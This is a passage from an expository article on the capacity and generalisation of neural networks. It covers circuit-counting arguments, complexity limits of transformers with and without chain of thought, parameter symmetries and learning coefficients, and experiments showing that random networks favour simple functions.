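Baldi and Vershynin describe the simplest case, a network that can be built for any yes-or-no function of n bits. It has one hidden neuron for each input whose answer is yes, and an output neuron that fires when any hidden neuron does. One of the two algorithms for XOR in the nine-parameter network works this way. The construction may need as many as 2ⁿ hidden neurons, or 1.27 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Theorems for continuous functions similarly show that a single hidden layer, if it can be as wide as necessary, can approximate any such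 function on a bounded region as closely as desired. A capacity limit, however, applies to an architecture of fixed width.

A cleverer construction might need far fewer neurons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 that for most functions no such saving is possible. He was writing about circuits of electrical relays, but his argument also works for circuits of logic gates with two inputs each. In a circuit with n inputs and s gates, each gate computes one of 16 functions and takes its two inputs from the n + s available signals. There are therefore at most

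$$\left[16\,(n+s)^2\right]^s$$

circuits of that size. With 100 inputs and 6 × 10²⁷ gates, this comes to about 2 to the power of 1.13 × 10³⁰, while the number of functions is 2 to the power of 1.27 × 10³⁰. The difference between the exponents looks small, but it means that fewer than one function in 2 to the power of 10²⁹ has a circuit of that size. Almost every function of 100 inputs needs a circuit that is, to within a factor of a few hundred, as large as the full table of its answers.

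Shannon's argument proves that almost all functions lack small circuits, because functions far outnumber small circuits, but it doesn't identify which ones. Proving that a particular function lacks a small circuit means ruling out every small circuit that might compute it, and counting doesn't help with that. Many useful functions, such as addition and sorting, have short descriptions and small circuits. The near-zero share of functions a model can implement is therefore weak evidence about whether it can learn a particular useful task.

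Learning theory often uses a related number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) defines as the size of the largest set of inputs on which an architecture can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. For the two-input neuron it is 3, since a line can divide three corners of the square in every way but not all four. An architecture with VC dimension d has a capacity of at least d bits, because it needs 2^d functions for those d inputs alone. When the inputs have n bits, the capacity is at most about n times d. For ReLU networks, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension can grow roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, with a further logarithmic factor. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves an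 upper limit of order W × L × log(TW) for transformers with W parameters, L layers and a context of T tokens. In a different idealisation, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) proves that the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the input length and at most as its fourth power. The effect of a longer context thus depends on how one models the network. With finite precision, the VC dimension also cannot exceed the number of bits in the parameters.

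### What a single pass cannot do

A parameter count also doesn't measure how many operations a network can perform in sequence. The 384 experts in a layer of Kimi K2 run in parallel, so doubling the number of experts throughout the model would nearly double the bits in its parameters without adding any steps between input and output.

A transformer is a stack of attention and feed-forward layers, and each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number.

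The proof assumes that the number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and that the feed-forward networks need little working memory. It also assumes that the number of bits in each intermediate value grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to record a position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over all the tokens, which requires threshold gates but no additional depth as the number of tokens grows. A fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

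Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a single pass then cannot solve exactly for long inputs, including systems of linear equations, some planning problems, and deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. Each result depends on a conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than some class that contains it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length. Shannon's argument leaves the same difficulty, because it shows that most functions need large circuits but not how to prove that a specific function does.

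The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a correct answer at any particular length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle. It covers regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading a text symbol by symbol. A fixed-depth transformer cannot check all such patterns at every length, again under a standard conjecture, but a depth that grows as the logarithm of the length is enough. Adding a list of numbers in pairs saves steps in a similar way, since doubling the list adds only one round.

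By one calculation, 32 layers are enough to recognise certain patterns in texts of 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. These figures imply four extra layers for each doubling of the length, so 61 layers, the depth of Kimi K2, would be enough for about 16,000 symbols. The calculation shows that suitable parameters exist in an idealised transformer, in which attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score. It doesn't guarantee that training will find them, though in the experiments the depth models needed to learn these patterns closely matched the theory.

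Width is a poor substitute for depth here, because recognising these patterns at a fixed depth would require the width to grow faster than any power of the input length. Running the same layers more than once, as GLM-5.4 does, also adds depth, so it can enlarge the class of problems a model can solve without increasing the number of settings.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, shows that the TC⁰ limit holds even at precision far beyond practical use. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers given enough blank tokens along with the input can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. The blank tokens add room for parallel work but no information.

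*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of precision, width and depth. If the number of bits per value is fixed, padded transformers can only solve problems in AC⁰. Circuits in this class have no threshold gates and provably cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1. If the number of bits grows as the logarithm of the input length, padded transformers can solve the problems in the larger class TC⁰, and adding more precision or width does not extend this further. Adding depth does, unless the circuit classes above TC⁰ turn out to be equal to it. Real models have fixed precision and bounded contexts, so neither class describes them exactly.

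*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that models combining attention with linear recurrent layers, which update a running memory as they process the input, can express tasks that neither kind of layer can express alone. These hybrids still do most of their computation in parallel, about as much as transformers do.

### Written intermediate steps

A model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, each of which can use the results of earlier passes.

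*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the class of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes out. The table combines its results with those that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
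| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps on an ordinary computer |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer program can compute |

The positive results come from making the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To read the current cell of the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's position, then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there.

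For this construction, Merrill and Sabharwal again assume that attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens, and they make small changes to how the network masks and rescales its values. Their upper limits hold without these changes. They also note that a polynomial number of passes may be far too many in practice. Taking n² steps on a 10,000-token input would mean writing 100 million tokens.

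Letting a network write intermediate steps before it answers does not raise the limit of bP bits. If the rule for choosing each token is fixed, each parameter setting still determines one function from prompt to final answer. That function may be one that no setting could compute in a single pass, but there cannot be more functions than settings.

One function can cover many algorithms. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that takes a description of a TC⁰ circuit and an input in its prompt, and evaluates the circuit on that input. Its parameters stay the same whichever circuit the prompt describes. A count of functions includes this transformer only once, although a user could reasonably say that it can carry out every algorithm that fits in the prompt.

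All these results concern what a model could do with some choice of parameters. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers models that are already trained. It proves that when a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the original's content, such as filler, the model can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit for the task, however it was trained.

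Researchers tested this on a task in which the model must combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, into a single rearrangement. Guessing is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote out the running result were correct at every length from 8 to 128, but fell to the level of guessing when the researchers erased what they had written. Models trained without written steps succeeded only on short sequences, and those with more layers handled longer ones. The prediction that no fixed-depth circuit can beat guessing on this task depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain the task, but the measurements don't depend on that assumption.

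He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. Nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on these problems, so the drop is weaker evidence of a limit on depth than the results with rearrangements. A model trained to rely on its chain might do badly without it even on a problem that a single pass could solve.

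## Why many parameter settings give the same function

Many parameter settings compute the same function, but the limit of bP bits counts each setting separately. Exact duplicates are easy to count, and excluding them barely lowers the limit in large networks. Whole regions of settings also compute almost the same function, and this approximate overlap has a much larger effect but is much harder to measure.

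### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

The order of the neurons within a hidden layer does not affect the function a network computes, apart from rounding. If two neurons swap places and each keeps its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order. A layer of N hidden neurons therefore has N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1) orderings that all give the same function.

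Some activation functions, such as tanh, also allow sign flips. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that gives opposite outputs for opposite totals. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels the change. On a small scale, these two operations account for the eight settings behind each way of computing XOR in the nine-parameter network.

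Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, worked out the structure of these operations for tanh networks. Swaps and flips leave the size of every weight unchanged, so all the copies of an optimal setting lie on one sphere. A search for the optimum could stay within a wedge or cone that fills only "a minute fraction" of the space.

The fraction is tiny, but it barely changes the count in bits. A layer with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 hidden neurons and 1,024 outputs has 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 weights, or about 134 million bits at 16 bits each. The base-2 logarithm of 4,096! is about 43,000, so the orderings of the hidden neurons account for 0.03 per cent of those bits. Sign flips add one bit per neuron, or 4,096 bits. Orderings and sign flips together give a typical setting more than 10¹⁴²⁵² copies, but discounting these copies reduces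 the number of bits by less than 0.1 per cent.

In Kimi K2, swaps account for an even smaller share, about 0.003 per cent of the bits in the experts' weights. Specifying the order of the 2,048 inner neurons in one expert takes about 19,600 bits, while the expert's weights take up 705 million bits at 16 bits each. The 384 experts in a layer can also be reordered if the router's weights are reordered to match, but this adds fewer than 3,000 bits per layer.

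ReLU neurons allow rescaling instead of sign flips. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights 3 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 4. For inputs 2 and 1, its total is 6, which the outgoing weight multiplies to 24. If the incoming weights and bias double and the outgoing weight halves, the total is 12 and the result is still 24. Any positive factor works, so with real-valued parameters each hidden neuron adds one direction in which the parameters can vary without changing the function. The layer above would have 4,096 such directions in a parameter space of 8.4 million dimensions.

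At finite precision, rescaling by most factors requires rounding some weights. Powers of two generally avoid this because they change only a stored number's exponent, which records its scale. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, so exact rescaling by powers of two accounts for at most about 8 bits per neuron. With ReLU neurons, swaps and rescaling together would then account for less than 0.06 per cent of the layer's bits.

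### Hidden symmetries

Swaps and rescaling work for every setting of a ReLU network. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which particular settings have further freedom:

- A neuron may never fire. Beyond the first hidden layer, a neuron receives only outputs that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, small changes to them have no effect.
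- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together. The weight between them then makes no difference.
- A later neuron may output zero wherever certain earlier parameters matter, which erases their influence.
- The outputs of a layer may be confined to a flat slice of the available space. If two neurons always give the same output, for example, a neuron in the next layer depends only on the sum of its two weights for them, and one weight can rise as the other falls.

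Grigsby and colleagues tested how common such settings are by drawing 5,000 random settings for each of several small architectures and estimating the functional dimension of each setting. Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. At a setting with the maximum value, rescalings are the only small continuous changes that leave the function the same. With four layers of weights, 25 per cent of settings reached the maximum at a width of 5, 48 per cent at 10 and 66 per cent at 15. With six layers, the shares were 1, 3 and 5 per cent. The method can only underestimate functional dimension, so the true shares may be higher.

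In these experiments, the number of inputs grew with the width of the hidden layers. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share with full dimension fell slightly. Results from networks this small provide little evidence about a model with 61 layers and thousands of numbers per token, especially since language models have attention layers and mostly use smoother activation functions.

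The theory is also unsettled. Grigsby and colleagues published a proof that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a region of settings with non-zero volume has no hidden symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with a 2026 example showing that two conditions central to that proof are not sufficient. This puts the proof in doubt but not necessarily the result, and the later paper makes a similar claim in its title. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a complete classification for shallow networks, also from 2026.

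### Two error surfaces

Counting only exact symmetries misses settings that compute nearly the same function. A simple example is a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, so its settings fill a square of area 4. On one possible error surface the loss is w₁² + w₂², and on another it is w₁² × w₂². Both have a minimum of zero at the centre.

The first loss is below 0.0001 only inside a circle of radius 0.01, which has an area of π × 0.01², about 0.0003. The second is below 0.0001 wherever the product of the weights lies between −0.01 and 0.01. This cross-shaped region reaches all four sides of the square and has an area of 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), about 0.22.

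| Loss below | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁² × w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | about 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | about 10,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000000314 | 0.00408 | about 130,000 |

The second surface comes from a network with a single neuron, which has one incoming weight, w₁, and one outgoing weight, w₂. The neuron passes its total on unchanged, so an input of 1 gives the output w₁ × w₂. If the correct output is 0, the squared error is w₁² × w₂². When either weight is zero, the other can take any value without changing the output, and this freedom is called degeneracy.

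The same surface arises when either of two parts of a network can make up for the loss of the other. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of an output a + b − ab with both parameters at 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero changes it to 0. They found a similar redundancy in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, among the eight attention heads (parallel units) of the first attention layer. On a bracket-matching task, removing all eight heads did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

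### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how quickly such regions shrink. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The bowl w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1 and m = 1, so dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. Dividing ε by 100 would divide its area by 10 without the logarithm, but because of the logarithm the area in the table falls by factors of only 7.1 and then 7.7.

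Classical statistics assumes that every setting gives a different function and that the loss rises as the square of the distance from its minimum in every direction. Under those assumptions, λ is half the number of parameters, so Kimi K3 would have a λ of 1.4 trillion. Degeneracy lowers λ because a direction with no effect on the loss contributes 0 instead of ½, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼.

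The coefficient λ is also roughly the number of extra bits of information about the setting needed each time an already small tolerance is halved, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. At a tolerance of 0.0001, locating the low-loss region within the square takes 13.6 bits for the bowl and 4.2 for the cross.

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which weights every setting by how well it fits the data. With n training examples, the most weight goes to the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss per example. A region with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10 therefore gets more weight than one with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50 until there are about 43,000 examples. After that, the second region's better fit outweighs its smaller volume. Gradient descent is not designed to follow this rule, and the evidence that it behaves similarly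 comes from experiments. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches of examples or more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next), its estimated λ was lower and its accuracy on new images was higher.

### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating λ exactly is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law to the neighbourhood of one trained setting, and estimate it by sampling. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the trained setting w*. Each step combines a small move against the slope on a batch of examples, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. The estimate comes from the average loss along the way:

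$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big[\text{average loss of the samples} - L(w^*)\big].$$

The inverse temperature β determines how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. In an ideal bowl, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep it is. Multiplying by nβ gives ½ per direction, so the formula's result is half the number of constrained directions.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose neurons pass on their totals unchanged and whose true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. In *From Global to Local* (2025), Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks of this type and found that a version of SGLD with a separate step size for each parameter worked best.

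The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too quickly far from the minimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N is two or more. SGLD still seems to measure the neighbourhood of a minimum correctly, and no theorem explains why.

### Results from language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The coefficient rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models. They also rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher coefficients needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over selected stretches of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (a perfect line has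 1).

That fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The coefficient and the required number of levels both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise together would correlate. The paper's theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number of levels itself.

A larger problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. Their approximate formula for the bits needed per parameter is (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. For λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, it gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The formula omits smaller terms and applies only when ε is small, but a result this low suggests that the estimates are useful at most for comparing checkpoints of one model. The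 estimates also change with β, although in theory they should not.

Ji and colleagues also found that, in Pythia-1B, sampling with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer close to the trained weights. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the result reflected the pull instead of the model.

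They therefore kept their own samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and examined each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward networks at 154 points in training. They also calculated how steeply the loss rises in different directions. At the precision they could reach, the number of constrained directions kept growing as they counted smaller changes in the predictions, and a test a hundred times stricter gave about fifteen times as many. The number would have leveled off if some directions were clearly constrained and the rest clearly free.

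At the end of training, the estimates for individual components correlated with their importance, which was measured by removing each one. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task. Other researchers had already applied such methods to a larger network, a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 9 billion parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents an alternative that may avoid long sampling runs by estimating the volume around a trained setting directly from a small number of samples.

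### Unequal shares

The number of parameter settings overstates the number of functions, and no single correction factor fixes this, because some functions have more settings than others. In the network that multiplies its input by w₁ × w₂, the settings with a product within 0.01 of 0 cover an area of 0.224, and those with a product within 0.01 of 0.5 cover 0.028. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has eight times the share of the function that halves its input, or eleven times if the margin is 0.001.

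The same imbalance appears in the nine-parameter network, where each constant function has 20,896 settings and XOR has only 16. Swaps and flips can turn one setting into at most eight, so most of the constant functions' settings exist because some parameters can change without affecting the output.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, the exact symmetries lower the capacity limit of 11.2 trillion bits by a tiny fraction of one per cent. Degeneracy could lower it much further, but the learning coefficient cannot be used to calculate by how much, because it describes only the region around one trained setting, while capacity depends on all the functions the architecture can compute.

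## Experiments that sample networks at random

In a small enough network, researchers can measure each function's share of the parameter settings by drawing millions of settings at random and counting how often each function comes up. The counts also help to explain why trained networks do well on new data. If training mostly arrives at functions that are common among random settings, the architecture accounts for much of that success. Otherwise, the explanation has to come from how gradient descent changes the parameters.

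### Two thousand random parameters

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output, for a total of 2,001 parameters. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions from seven bits to one, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. They drew the parameters at random between ten million and ten billion times, from Gaussian (bell-shaped) and uniform distributions, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

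If every function had the same share, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. In fact, some functions came up over and over. Ranked from the most common to the least, their frequencies closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\, r},$$

where r is the rank. According to this formula, which has no adjustable constants, the most common function takes about 1.1 per cent of all draws. Half of the draws go to the 2⁶⁴ most common functions, which are only one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of the total. The choice of distribution for the parameters had very little effect on the curve.

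At the last rank, the formula gives a frequency 39 orders of magnitude below that of the first. Most of this range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws cannot measure a frequency below one in ten billion and so cover only about eight of the 39 orders. Functions that appear just once also look more common than they are, because their estimated frequency is one divided by the number of draws even if the true value is far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues left these functions out when they compared frequency with complexity.

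### Why the common functions are simple

The usual theoretical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. No program can calculate it for every object, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens files by finding repeated passages. They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs, in the numerical order of the inputs. The method cuts the string into words, ending each word as soon as it matches nothing earlier in the string. The alternating string 0101… has only three words: 0, 1, and all the rest, which repeats what came before.

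The complexity is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. The alternating string therefore scores 21, and a string with twelve words scores 84. Constant strings score 7 by definition. Every function that came up often had a low score. Other measures, such as the size of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

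A bound related to the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}.$$

Here K̃(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. If a equals 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest frequency a function can have.

Given a description of the parameter-function map, one could in principle calculate how often each function comes up, then assign short codes to common functions and long codes to rare ones. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/P) bits for a function with probability P. The map's description and the code together identify the function, so its shortest description can't be much longer than the two combined, and this gives the bound. If a function needs 100 bits beyond the description of the map, its probability cannot be much higher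 than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This argument is useful only if the map has a short description. For a neural network, the description is a procedure that reads the parameters, puts them into the architecture and evaluates the network on every combination of input values. The procedure's length grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the table of a typical function's outputs doubles in length with each added input. But with seven inputs the table has only 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a network could easily be as long. At this size, the bound is only a guide to what the experiment should find, and the evidence comes from the random draws.

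The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but it doesn't prove that a bias exists, since an architecture that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions equal shares would also satisfy it. The bound requires that there are many more settings than functions, that the map is non-linear, and that the map doesn't mainly produce outputs that look random but have a short description, like the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition perhaps the least understood.

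Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could express more of them. As the number of hidden layers rose from two to eight, the draws shifted back towards simple functions.

### From a random draw to an error rate

The share of random networks that fit a training set limits how badly a learner can do on new examples, provided it chooses among the fitting functions in proportion to their shares. If P(U) is the probability that a random network gives the correct answer on all m training examples, a theorem from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes limits the expected error rate ε on new examples:

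$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples.

P(U) is far too small to measure by drawing networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide network with random parameters, the outputs for any list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines its shape. For a network with layers of 784 neurons and a list of ten images, the frequencies from this approximation closely matched those from actual draws.

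They applied the theorem to a convolutional network, an image-processing design that reuses the same small set of weights across the picture. It was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, sorted into two classes. The theorem gave an upper limit of 13.4 per cent on the error, and the trained network's error was 2.3 per cent. Working backwards from the limit gives a P(U) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. Tossing a coin for each label would get all 10,000 right with a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. A random network is therefore extremely unlikely to fit the images, but about 10²³⁹⁰ times as likely as coin tosses to do so. On photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the limit was 48.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the network's error was 32.0 per cent.

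### Random draws and gradient descent

The theorem assumes that training selects functions in proportion to their shares. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption on their seven-input network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left 1,024 functions that fit, and found that training reached each function about as often as the Gaussian process predicted. The agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights in the Gaussian process. They also had to use variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, because plain SGD did not reach zero error on this task.

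In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, or about 1.85 million parameters, and classified MNIST digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starts, and stopped each run when the network classified every image correctly. They recorded its answers on 100 other images. Two networks with the same 100 answers counted as the same function, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions fitted the training data. They compared the trained networks with a million functions drawn from the Gaussian process, restricted to those that fit the training data.

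The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each sample. A given function's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Networks trained by gradient descent did slightly worse than those drawn at random, misclassifying 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, compared with 1.61 per cent. Mingard and colleagues found a similar correlation with other optimisers, pictures of clothing and film reviews, though the agreement was looser in some cases that required further approximations.

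The chance of an error differed greatly from one test image to another, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's frequency is roughly the product of the chances of its result on each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few ambiguous digits will therefore produce similar lists of functions, which explains part of this agreement. The result still shows that random drawing and gradient descent generalise in much the same way on this task, but the 913 shared functions may not be stronger evidence of this than similar errors on the same images would be.

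The random sample also came from a formula for infinitely wide networks, and the comparison covers only functions common enough to appear. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions are wrong on about half of the test images. Mingard and colleagues could estimate how likely such functions are under random drawing, but not under gradient descent. They conjectured that these functions are just as unlikely under gradient descent.

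In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks instead of using the formula. Their method, guess and check, generates random parameter settings, without using gradients, until one classifies every training example correctly. Their results include tests on 16 MNIST images in two classes, using a small convolutional network at different widths. According to Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose's summary in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

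Guess and check is limited to a few images because the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of images. If each answer were a coin toss, fitting 16 images would take 65,536 draws on average, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. A bias towards simple functions reduces these numbers, but not enough for realistic training sets. For larger training sets, with up to 1,000 examples in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues used methods that try random changes and keep the ones that help. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. With all thirteen, the network generalised far better than a linear model. Such comparisons show that good generalisation doesn't require gradients, but they don't test random draws, because the gradient-free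 methods still improve a network step by step.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that gradient descent does affect generalisation. They compared random networks that fit a small training set with networks that SGD had trained to fit it, at different widths and depths. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, and this benefit came from SGD rather than the architecture. Deeper networks generalised worse whether they were trained with SGD or drawn at random, so the harm came from the architecture.

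The finding about width restricts what the earlier experiments can show about large models, because developers have made their models much wider over time. If random networks do not improve with width but trained ones do, the shares of the functions can't explain why larger models generalise better. But Peleg and Hein's result applies to small training sets, whereas Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 images. The volume hypothesis is the idea that the relative volumes of different solutions explain generalisation. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) still describe its validity for wide and deep networks as an open question. They study it mathematically for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the layers are matrices multiplied together.

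### Weakening the preference for simplicity

If the preference for simple functions is what makes networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. ReLU networks are unsuitable for testing this, because their preference barely changes with the scale of the random weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses tanh neurons instead. In a deep tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the resulting functions become erratic.

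Their network had seven binary inputs and ten layers, with 40 neurons in each hidden layer. They varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 and drew 100 million random settings of the weights. They also trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the rest. With simple target functions, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 made significantly more errors than those that started at 1. With very complex targets, both did badly.

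At a scale of 8, random sampling still favored simple functions, and the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as common as the average function. But complex functions together received almost all the draws, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions outnumber the simplest ones by something like 2¹²⁸, while 10²⁵ is only about 2⁸³.

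At a scale of 1, a function's frequency fell with its complexity K at a rate of about 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in the number of functions as K rises. Each level of complexity therefore received a similar total share, and simple solutions had a realistic chance of being drawn. In a further test with 100 training inputs, 10,000 networks at a scale of 1 produced no solution with a complexity much above 70, and 10,000 at a scale of 8 produced none much below 70.

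This is the best evidence that the bias affects generalisation, because the researchers changed the bias while keeping the architecture and task the same. But the weight scale also determines where training starts, so changing it may have altered the path of gradient descent as well as the functions' shares. The bias explanation gains support from Mingard and colleagues, who used only the shares and the training data to predict accurately which functions training would find.

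A preference for simplicity helps only if the target is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their ReLU network on truly random target functions, it did no better than random guessing on the remaining inputs. The preference also varies between architectures. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues report in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that the architecture determines a preferred level of complexity, which is already visible in networks with random weights.

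### Bad solutions that training can reach

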